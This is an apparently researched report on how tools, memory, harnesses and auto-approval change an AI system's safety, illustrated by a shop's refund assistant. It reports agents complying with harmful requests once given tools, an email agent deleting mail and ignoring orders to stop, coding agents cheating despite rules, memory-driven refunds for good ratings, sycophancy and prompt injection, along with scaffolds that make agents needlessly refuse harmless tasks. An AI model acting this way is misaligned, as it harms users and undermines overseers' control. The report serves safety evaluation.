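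The more tools a model called, the more often it failed, even on requests it had refused without tools. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the tool outputs bury the original request. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that is about to refuse has no reason to enlarge a photograph, so refusals would involve fewer tool calls anyway. A second test is more convincing: repeating the request and the image just before the final answer lowered every model's failure rate, by 7.6 percent on average.

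### Harm recognised but not refused

The same model can refuse a harmful request in one setting and comply with it in another. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this happens because the model needs to detect a higher level of harm before it refuses in the second setting, not because it fails to detect that the request is harmful.

To test this they looked at activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for benign ones and took the difference:

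r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

The vector r is a direction in the model's activation space. The extent to which a prompt's activations point along r is used to estimate how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. The researchers derived r from chat prompts and applied it to prompts with tools. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one with a probability of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the model, where guessing would give 0.5. The activations therefore still carried information about harmfulness when the prompts included tools.

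They then compared refusals at equal harm readings. In chat, most models refused almost regardless of the reading. With tools, they tended to comply up to a certain reading and refuse above it. In all eight models, the reading at which the model refused half the time was higher with tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. A model with tools may therefore still refuse the most blatant requests while complying with milder ones that it would have refused in chat.

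Gupta and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion. They too computed a direction from harmful and benign chat prompts, and found that the average reading for harmful requests was lower with tools in four of their five models. They interpret this as a weakened refusal signal. The two findings are compatible, because harmful and benign prompts can remain easy to tell apart if tools lower both sets of readings together. Rodríguez and colleagues observed a general shift of this kind, and found that it was no larger along the harm direction than along random ones.

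Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls by resetting it to its value in chat and running the models again. This stopped 24 percent of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20 percent of Mistral's, 34 percent of Command-R's and 13 percent of Llama's. It stopped 90 percent of Gemma's, though Gemma had made few to begin with. In most of these cases the models made no call at all rather than a safer one. Removing the signal altogether made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, whereas they should have refused less often if the signal simply produced refusals. The signal predicts unsafe calls well, but its weakening is at best a partial cause of them.

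If the buried-request effect that Takehi and colleagues propose is real, it must be separate from the one Rodríguez and colleagues measured, because they took their readings just before the model produced its first word, when no tool had yet returned anything. Rodríguez and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the higher threshold comes from pretraining, safety training or training in tool use. Until this is known, a deployer cannot predict from a model's description how much a tool will affect it.

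### Scaffolds with an explicit refusal step

If models refuse less readily when responding with tool calls, an integrator could add refusal as a tool the model can call. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called MOSAIC that does this. At each step the agent makes a plan, may write out a safety check of the planned action, and then either acts or refuses. To refuse, it calls a refusal tool with a reason, and this call ends the run.

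The researchers added this loop to GPT-4o and GPT-5. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06. On another benchmark, the scaffold reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 76 to 21 percent for GPT-4o and from 42 to 26 percent for GPT-5. Adding a scaffold therefore does not in itself make a model less safe.

The drawback was that the agents also refused harmless tasks in the scaffold, 19 percent of them for GPT-4o and 24 percent for GPT-5, up from a recorded rate of zero for both. That zero may be unreliable, because the study also records no refusals of openly malicious tasks without the scaffold, which fits poorly with GPT-5's low harm score. The harm scores are therefore a sounder basis for comparison than the refusal rates, and the true rise in needless refusals may be smaller. Agarwal and colleagues also report results for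 three open-weight models, but they retrained those models to use the loop, so both the weights and the scaffold changed.

Other attempts to build caution into a scaffold have had uneven results. Gringras's critic slightly raised accuracy on bias questions that the passage left open, from 96.8 to 98.6 percent, but lowered it from 84.9 to 67.9 percent on questions that the passage settled. In Gupta's study, a system prompt with explicit safety rules cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, compared with a neutral prompt, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen. An integrator who copies a safeguard from one model to another should expect to retest it, including on harmless requests.

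The safety argument also comes to depend on this kind of safeguard. If the shop relied on a refusal step to stop unjustified refunds, removing that step later to save time would invalidate the argument.

### What a chat-only refusal score supports

A refusal score from a chat test is evidence about the model in that chat, with that system prompt and scoring method. How well it predicts an agent's safety depends on what the agent produces. In the image tests, where the agent still answered in text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed least often both with and without tools, and the small model AdaReasoner failed most often in both conditions. Someone choosing between those models could therefore have used the test without tools as a rough guide.

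A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to how safely it acts as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B each refused about 94 percent of the AgentHarm tasks in chat, but when told to carry them out, Llama refused 10 percent and Gemma 78 percent. No single safety margin subtracted from the chat score would fit both models. In the chemistry tests, the change ranged from a large improvement to a worsening of 70 points.

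The shop would do better to rewrite its premise about declining harmful requests to refer to the model with the refund tool installed, and to test that. It should count the orders the assistant files, because a polite refusal in the reply doesn't prove that no order went through. Lee and colleagues also advise running the bare model on the same requests. Without that baseline, a tester can't tell whether a weakness was already in the model or came from the scaffold.

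Takehi and colleagues also tested a commercial product, the Agentic Vision mode of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which has its own built-in tools. The ordinary model failed to refuse 33.1 percent of the harmful requests and the agentic mode 48.2 percent, a larger rise than for any of the 11 models in the researchers' own scaffold. The researchers couldn't control the tools or how the product used them, so they couldn't trace the rise to its source. A customer who turns on the mode can measure the drop in refusals, but only Google can find out which part of the system caused it.

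## ChatGPT agent and the re-testing of dangerous capabilities

Besides testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, developers of the most capable models test whether it is able to carry them out. A model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is safe in that respect even if it never refuses a request. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the usual foundations of a frontier AI safety case, along with control (safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). Giving a model a browser or a command line is meant to extend what it can do, so it can weaken an inability argument.

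### What a failed attempt establishes

Let C be every configuration in which someone could run a model, meaning every combination of prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Testers try a much smaller set, T. Leaving chance aside,

best score in T ≤ best score in C

Success in testing proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still succeed in a configuration the testers did not try. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, testers must also assume that no other available configuration would do much better. When an integrator adds a tool, more configurations become available, so this assumption needs new support even though the model and its old scores have not changed.

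OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's capabilities. OpenAI therefore commits to testing with the best scaffolds available, the highest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

An inspection of the scaffold, such as the one that showed the shop's original assistant had no tools, establishes a limit on C itself. That limit holds only until the shop installs the refund tool.

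Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Its researchers argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the argument and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that they could not tell whether it covered the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. An engineer who gave Gemini a long-term memory could not have worked out whether the argument still applied. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research.

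Barrett and colleagues also doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent millions of orders into the market within 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything, but the software had access to a system that could place orders. A new permission could make a model dangerous in the same way, without making it more skilled.

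### What OpenAI combined and tested again

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined the abilities of two earlier products: deep research, which produces long reports, and Operator, which uses websites through a remote visual browser. It also had a terminal with limited network access for running code, and connectors to outside data sources such as Google Drive.

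OpenAI repeated its ordinary safety tests on ChatGPT agent, covering disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), false statements, images and bias. It also repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On more than 100 hacking challenges, the agent did about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither could break into a simulated online retailer's network unless the testers supplied part of the solution. The agent showed no improvement on AI research and software engineering. In biology, it had the highest score of any OpenAI model tested on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but scored below the median PhD scientist. It did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions.

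The browser made some of these results harder to interpret, because a model that can search the web may find published answers to test questions. For several tests, including the hacking challenges, OpenAI therefore concentrated on results without browsing. This is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but it weakens the argument that the finished product lacks a dangerous capability, because a real attacker would have the browser and could look up known weaknesses. Unpublished questions avoid this problem. OpenAI had a set of them on tacit laboratory knowledge, and browsing improved scores on that set somewhat.

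The computing budget also limits the conclusions. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so the results provide little evidence about what an attacker who can pay for a thousand attempts could do.

### New tools and a new model

ChatGPT agent was not simply o3 with more tools. OpenAI describes it as a new model in the same family, and trained it to resist prompt injection, to ask for confirmation and to refuse help with biological weapons. The weights therefore changed along with the tools, and a difference between the agent and o3 could come from either. To separate them, OpenAI would have to run the old and the new model on the same questions, each with and without the tools. The effect of the tools on the new model would then be

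score(new model, tools) − score(new model, no tools)

The card includes roughly this kind of comparison only for browsing, and only on some tests. Browsing helped with the tacit-knowledge questions but made no difference on machine-learning interview questions or on replicating AI papers. OpenAI published no capability comparison that isolates the terminal or the connectors.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio came closest to identifying what the tools contributed. Eight of its staff tested a version of the agent that did not refuse. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually failed, the agent failed as well. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. One would expect these results if the agent was better at finding information but knew no more biology. The size of the gain is unreliable because there were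 only ten questions and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 typically got wrong, which favours any other system.

While SecureBio was running two other tests, the agent's behavior apparently changed. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches and code. Its scores fell below o3's, so a tester who saw only those runs would have underestimated the system.

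### Why OpenAI treated the system as "High"

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but the company's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. If a developer compares each release only with the one before, a series of small improvements can cross the threshold without any single release looking dangerous. OpenAI therefore took the precaution of treating the agent as if it had High capability.

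The other evidence was mixed. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts tried a version without refusals and thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience. They also saw errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. In a separate study, people with no background in biology answered questions about making anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. On abrin, they averaged 50.5 percent with the agent and 44.7 percent without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without it. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but the study was too small to detect a modest one. The participants also used a near-final version of the product, so the study didn't measure what the model could do without refusals.

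*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that with this rating OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous capabilities. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI for taking this step without waiting for definitive evidence.

Two automated monitors check all of the agent's traffic, including its tool calls. The first picks out biology conversations, and the second, a reasoning model, assesses whether the content is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second caught 84 percent of the dangerous content. OpenAI also bans users who try to create biological threats and runs a bug bounty for people who find ways around the safeguards. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched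 them.

Other safeguards limited the tools themselves. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access, required users to supervise the agent's browser on sensitive sites such as bank accounts, and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that a prompt injection couldn't extract data from it. Training alone would not have been enough. In one test with the visual browser, the model resisted 67 percent of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data, compared with 75 percent for the o3 version of Operator.

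OpenAI said it might revisit the restrictions on the terminal, supervision and memory. Lifting any of them would call for a new assessment, as with the shop's refusal step.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treated new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, kept using the July versions under the same names. Anyone who cites "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a safety argument therefore needs to specify which month's version they mean.

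### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A comparison from September 2026 keeps the model the same and changes only the harness. It uses ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of game-like puzzles in which players have to work out the rules and goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

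The two best scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, so the table compares the harnesses at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

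TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. At maximum effort, the full test was also cheaper in the Provider Adapter, costing $17,332 compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness. A tester therefore cannot assume that a user with a small budget will get only weak performance.

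OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score to retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Many news reports later compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits making this comparison too.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But an argument that a model cannot do something should use the score from the best harness a user could obtain. Anyone who used the Standard result to argue that Astra could not solve a third of these puzzles would have been wrong the same day.

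None of these scores measures danger. They measure how well a model solves harmless puzzles with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures whether the model can complete a step towards a particular harm. OpenAI used separate evaluations to rate Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High, and *Path to Astra* describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The harness may also matter less in other tests, because keeping track of earlier reasoning should help a great deal in a long game but very little with a single question about a laboratory protocol.

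### When company rules call for new tests

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier, even if only for internal use. A significant change in deployment conditions, such as new features or the release of a model's weights, also counts if the existing reports are "no longer reasonably applicable". Minor updates count if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

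The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Somebody still has to decide whether a new tool has a plausible chance of mattering before anyone runs the tests that would show whether it does, and that judgement is difficult. The framework also covers only very severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, so the shop's refund tool would never trigger it.

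Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over when OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment apply. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to add the required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently over long periods. That condition appears in the framework's description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards, so both readings are possible. The scaffold partly determines how long a model can work alone, so on OpenAI's reading a better scaffold could make the safeguards necessary without a new model.

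In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and after early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Including access is useful because the review then covers the model's permissions as well as its skill. But adding a connector after release doesn't move the model to a new stage, so this review alone might not catch it.

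Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. According to Barrett and colleagues' description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google tests at regular intervals against a lower "alert threshold". If a model stays below it, Google assumes that models developed before the next test will not reach the critical level. Scheduled tests happen even if nobody notices an important change, but a new scaffold could be in use for some time before the next one.

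Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest, but at only 34 percent; the median was 18 percent. Anthropic was the only company to document in detail a role like that of a dedicated executive risk officer, which makes it easier to see who is responsible for a decision. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores are based on the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and on what companies promised rather than what they did, so they do not show how good Anthropic's current rules for re-testing are.

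### Leaving a margin for better scaffolds

Testers can allow for future improvements by setting the alert threshold below the score they consider dangerous. If D is the dangerous score and m is the largest gain they expect before the next test, the alert threshold is

A = D − m

If D is 60 percent and m is 15 points, then A is 45 percent. A model that scores 50 percent is not yet dangerous by this measure, but it fails the test because a better scaffold might take it past 60. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. OpenAI says it accounts for uncertainty about future scaffolds in its assessments, but its framework doesn't give a figure for m. OpenAI's precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent served much the same purpose as a margin.

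But nobody knows what m should be. For Astra, changing the harness added 36 to 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort, and that was one model on one test. A margin of 15 points would have been too small at every setting. With a margin of 81 points, the alert threshold in the example would be below zero, so every model would fail. The effect also varied in the chemistry experiments, where the same agent scaffold could sharply increase one model's harmful answers and have no effect on another's.

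Testers could make a better guess by running older models in newer scaffolds and measuring the gains. They could also test more often when scaffolds are improving quickly. But past gains may be a poor guide when a developer is actively trying to build many of the capabilities that would undermine its argument, as Barrett and colleagues note Google is. They want a safety case to state what observed behavior would make it invalid. A developer who did this would depend less on the forecast, because it would stop relying on the old test once it saw that behavior.

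A margin also works better for gradual improvements, such as better prompts or context management, than for a tool that removes an obstacle. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, could complete the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model that can only answer questions cannot carry out any of the physical steps, whatever its score, but it may be able to carry out many of them if someone connects it to an automated laboratory. The connected system therefore needs its own test.

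## Adding memory to a deployed assistant

A test of a system with a new tool shows how that system behaves on the day of the test. If the system also has memory, each conversation can change how it behaves in later ones, even though nobody has altered the model, the tools or the code.

### How an assistant remembers

Because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, the scaffold sends it the history of the session each time. In a long session, this history eventually approaches the limit of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

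ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the window and α is a fraction set in the scaffold. At that point the scaffold asks a model to summarise the session, discards the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. What survives depends on the scaffold. In the tests that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the system prompt stayed in place, but the user's instructions survived only if the summary repeated them. The scaffold in *RECAP* (2026) also keeps the original task prompt and the agent's latest action.

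Other kinds of memory outlast the session. The scaffold may save notes, such as a customer's preferred language, and add them to every later prompt. It may also store records of past sessions and retrieve the ones most similar to a new request. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the output of such an agent as

y = π([x; M(x)])

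where π is the model, x the request and M(x) the retrieved records. The same model can therefore answer the same request differently once the store has changed. Finally, an agent may save a tool or routine that it has written and run it again in later tasks.

| Mechanism | Premise it can make false |
|---|---|
| Summary of a full context | Earlier instructions are still in the prompt |
| Saved notes | Each session starts from the state that the testers used |
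| Retrieval from past sessions | An input affects only the session in which it arrives |
| Stored tools and routines | The tools in use are the ones somebody inspected |

Testers usually start the assistant with an empty memory. The shop shares one memory across all its customers, so such a test represents only the first customer. If the assistant could also store and run routines, the premise that it can only write text would become false.

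### Instructions lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It started deleting emails in bulk and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

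Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, but a conference speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. Yue's explanation, that an instruction was lost, also doesn't account for why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the instruction, but in only 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had already changed the task to deleting emails.

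Salle and colleagues found similar losses with stronger models. They gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access, and asked for summaries that preserved the user's constraints. On average, the first summary still omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Summarizing more often had little effect on the task scores of Opus and GPT-5.4, because an agent can reread its files to see what it has built. It can't recover an omitted rule that appeared only in the conversation, so a team that monitored only task scores would have missed the problem. The lost rules did not explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

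In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81 percent of users' constraints, compared with 17 percent in Wang's controlled tests. Part of the gap is probably due to the models, because Wang and colleagues mostly used open-weight models to write the summaries. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Safety instructions usually belong to the last two groups.

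An integrator can keep such instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a list, which the scaffold then attached to the summary. The list kept over 90 percent of the constraints in all three test settings, and the agent complied with 93 to 96 percent. A mail tool that waits for the user to click a button before deleting emails would be even more reliable, because it works whatever the summary contains.

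### The "Misevolve" experiments

Yue's agent forgot something it needed, but an agent can also become less safe because of what it remembers, as Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied agents that improve themselves by retraining the model, which changes its weights, or by accumulating memory, creating tools or rearranging their workflow, which do not. They called it "misevolution" when this self-improvement leads to harm.

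In one test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of programming tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It was then asked to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in the prompt. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the share of requests that produced harmful code from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

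In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Given these histories, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took an action that aimed for good feedback but harmed the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. The researchers designed the histories to elicit this behavior, so these rates don't measure how often real histories would have the same effect.

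They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, which is closer to the shop's situation. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, behaved steadily until its safety collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. One rewarded mistake seems to have been enough to cause the collapse, though the size of the collapse is uncertain because they checked the agent's behavior with only ten test requests at a time.

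The tool experiment had 25 cases. In each, the agent first received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task in which reusing the tool could be dangerous, for example because the new archive might write files outside the chosen folder. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", which fits only the worst model.) All these agents could store tools, so the results don't show how much storing tools added to the rate of unsafe behavior.

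In 34.5 percent of cases the saved tool was faulty, and in 31 percent the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning each tool before saving it could catch only the first kind of failure. Shao and colleagues recommend this scan plus a second check whenever the agent reuses a tool, though they tested neither. They also found that agents rarely rejected malicious tools from outside.

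Rearranging the workflow also had a large effect. An automatic optimiser produced a harmless-looking design that generates three answers and combines them. With the same model, refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, because the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful.

As a simple remedy, the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

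### Later tests on other models

Zhao and colleagues provide the best check of the memory result. They tested seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks, and unsafe behavior increased in every model on all three of their benchmarks. To test whether longer prompts might be the cause, they also removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out.

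| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore accounts for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to records of completed tasks, which show an agent how to proceed but give no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more records at a time made GPT-4o less safe. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. The effect on Claude was much smaller than the 45-point drop in Shao's coding agent, so that drop isn't a good estimate for other systems.

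*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo et al., 2026) started agents with a mixture of correct and misleading memories and ran three rounds, saving each answer in memory for the next round. DeepSeek-V3.2's failure rate on tasks with tools rose from 73.5 to 94.0 percent when a simulated user rewarded risky shortcuts, and from 75.9 to 84.3 percent without that feedback. But accumulating memory doesn't always make an agent less safe. Qwen3-Next-80B's failure rate on plain questions fell from 84.2 to 79.6 percent without feedback.

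*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes between saving an unsafe memory and acting on it. Its agents saved their own skills while working on tasks, some of them malicious. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session, so counting unsafe skills alone would overstate the danger.

### Memory in ChatGPT

Evidence from products in use is weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that users' stored memories made the problem worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

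OpenAI's update also changed the weights and added a training reward based on users' ratings, so it doesn't show the effect of memory alone. OpenAI suspects that its planned improvements to the handling of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone, caused the sycophancy in combination. The results of offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy.

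### Poisoned memory

Someone can also corrupt a memory on purpose. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false or malicious record into the store and the agent acts on it when a later request retrieves it. That request may come from a customer who has done nothing wrong, so a filter that examines only the current message would miss the cause. The shop's shared store is especially exposed because any customer can add to what the assistant reads when serving others.

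### Re-assessing an assistant with memory

The shop can begin by running the same requests with several prepared memory stores. One might be empty, another full of ordinary conversations, and a third might include a customer's praise for an unjustified refund. Some sessions should be long enough to trigger compaction, which Yue's test inbox never did. If the results get worse, a prompt of equal length without the memories, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, will help show whether the memories are responsible.

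Other tests have to run across sessions. A tester could state a false refund policy in one conversation and have a colleague ask for a refund in a later one. The shop should record whether the scaffold saved the statement, whether the scaffold retrieved it and whether the assistant acted on it, because each failure needs a different fix.

Limits on what the scaffold may save reduce the number of tests. Suppose the store can contain any combination of 20 notes. There are then

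2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible stores, and a set of 200 requests would take about 210 million runs. If the scaffold retrieves at most three notes at a time, the number of combinations the model can see falls to

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351

which still means 270,200 runs. If the shop instead gives each customer a separate record with only a language (four options), a delivery preference (three) and whether a return is open (yes or no), there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states and 4,800 runs. The shop could test them all. The drawback is that the assistant will no longer remember a complaint that fits none of the fields.

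Staff also need to be able to inspect and delete what the assistant has stored. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that many retrieval databases first mark a record as deleted and remove it only later. Deleting a conversation also doesn't delete the agent's notes on what it learned from it, so each note should be labeled with the session it came from. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent's state so operators can return to one they have checked.

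### Memories that nobody tested

If the assistant saves free text, no test set can cover every customer's memory, but testers can sample memory stores from the live system. Suppose they draw 300 at random, run a test on each and see no failures. If a fraction p of all stores would fail, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 1 percent. The testers can then be fairly confident that fewer than one store in a hundred would fail that test. The estimate goes out of date as the stores grow, and it doesn't apply to a store that an attacker has prepared.

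Monitoring can detect some later changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes logging what a system learns and re-evaluating it when its behavior moves too far from the tested state. The paper focuses on models whose weights change during use and treats memory as an easier case because operators can delete a stored document. The shop could adapt the proposal by running the same 50 refund requests every night with the assistant's current memories, and pausing the saving of new memories if the assistant approves noticeably more of the requests than before.

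A nightly check can still allow a day of bad refunds, since one rewarded mistake may be enough to change the assistant's behavior. A refund limit in the payment software would cap the loss until the check runs, whatever the assistant has remembered.

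## Coding agents that stop asking for permission

If the shop switches to automatic approval, it removes the employee who confirms each refund but doesn't change the assistant. Many users of coding agents, which edit software and run commands on a programmer's computer, have been making the same kind of change by no longer approving each action. The companies that make these agents have published figures on how often users approve actions, what users miss when reviewing them, and how an automatic check compares.

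### Four ways to supervise a coding agent

The strictest arrangement is a prompt before every command or file change, which was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until August 2026. A user can instead approve a whole class of actions. OpenAI (2026), describing its own use of Codex, explains that a user can approve one action or all actions of that type for the session. A user can also let the agent finish and check only the result, usually a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are merged into the shared code. Another option is to have a second model decide on risky actions in the user's place. Some teams combine these methods. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a group at Adobe that lets a model approve the agent's actions and has engineers review the finished pull requests.

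A safety argument that counts the person as a safeguard assumes that they see the action, understand it, have time to consider it, can still stop it, and don't make the same mistakes as the system.

| Method | Sees it | Understands it | Has time | Can stop it | Errs independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
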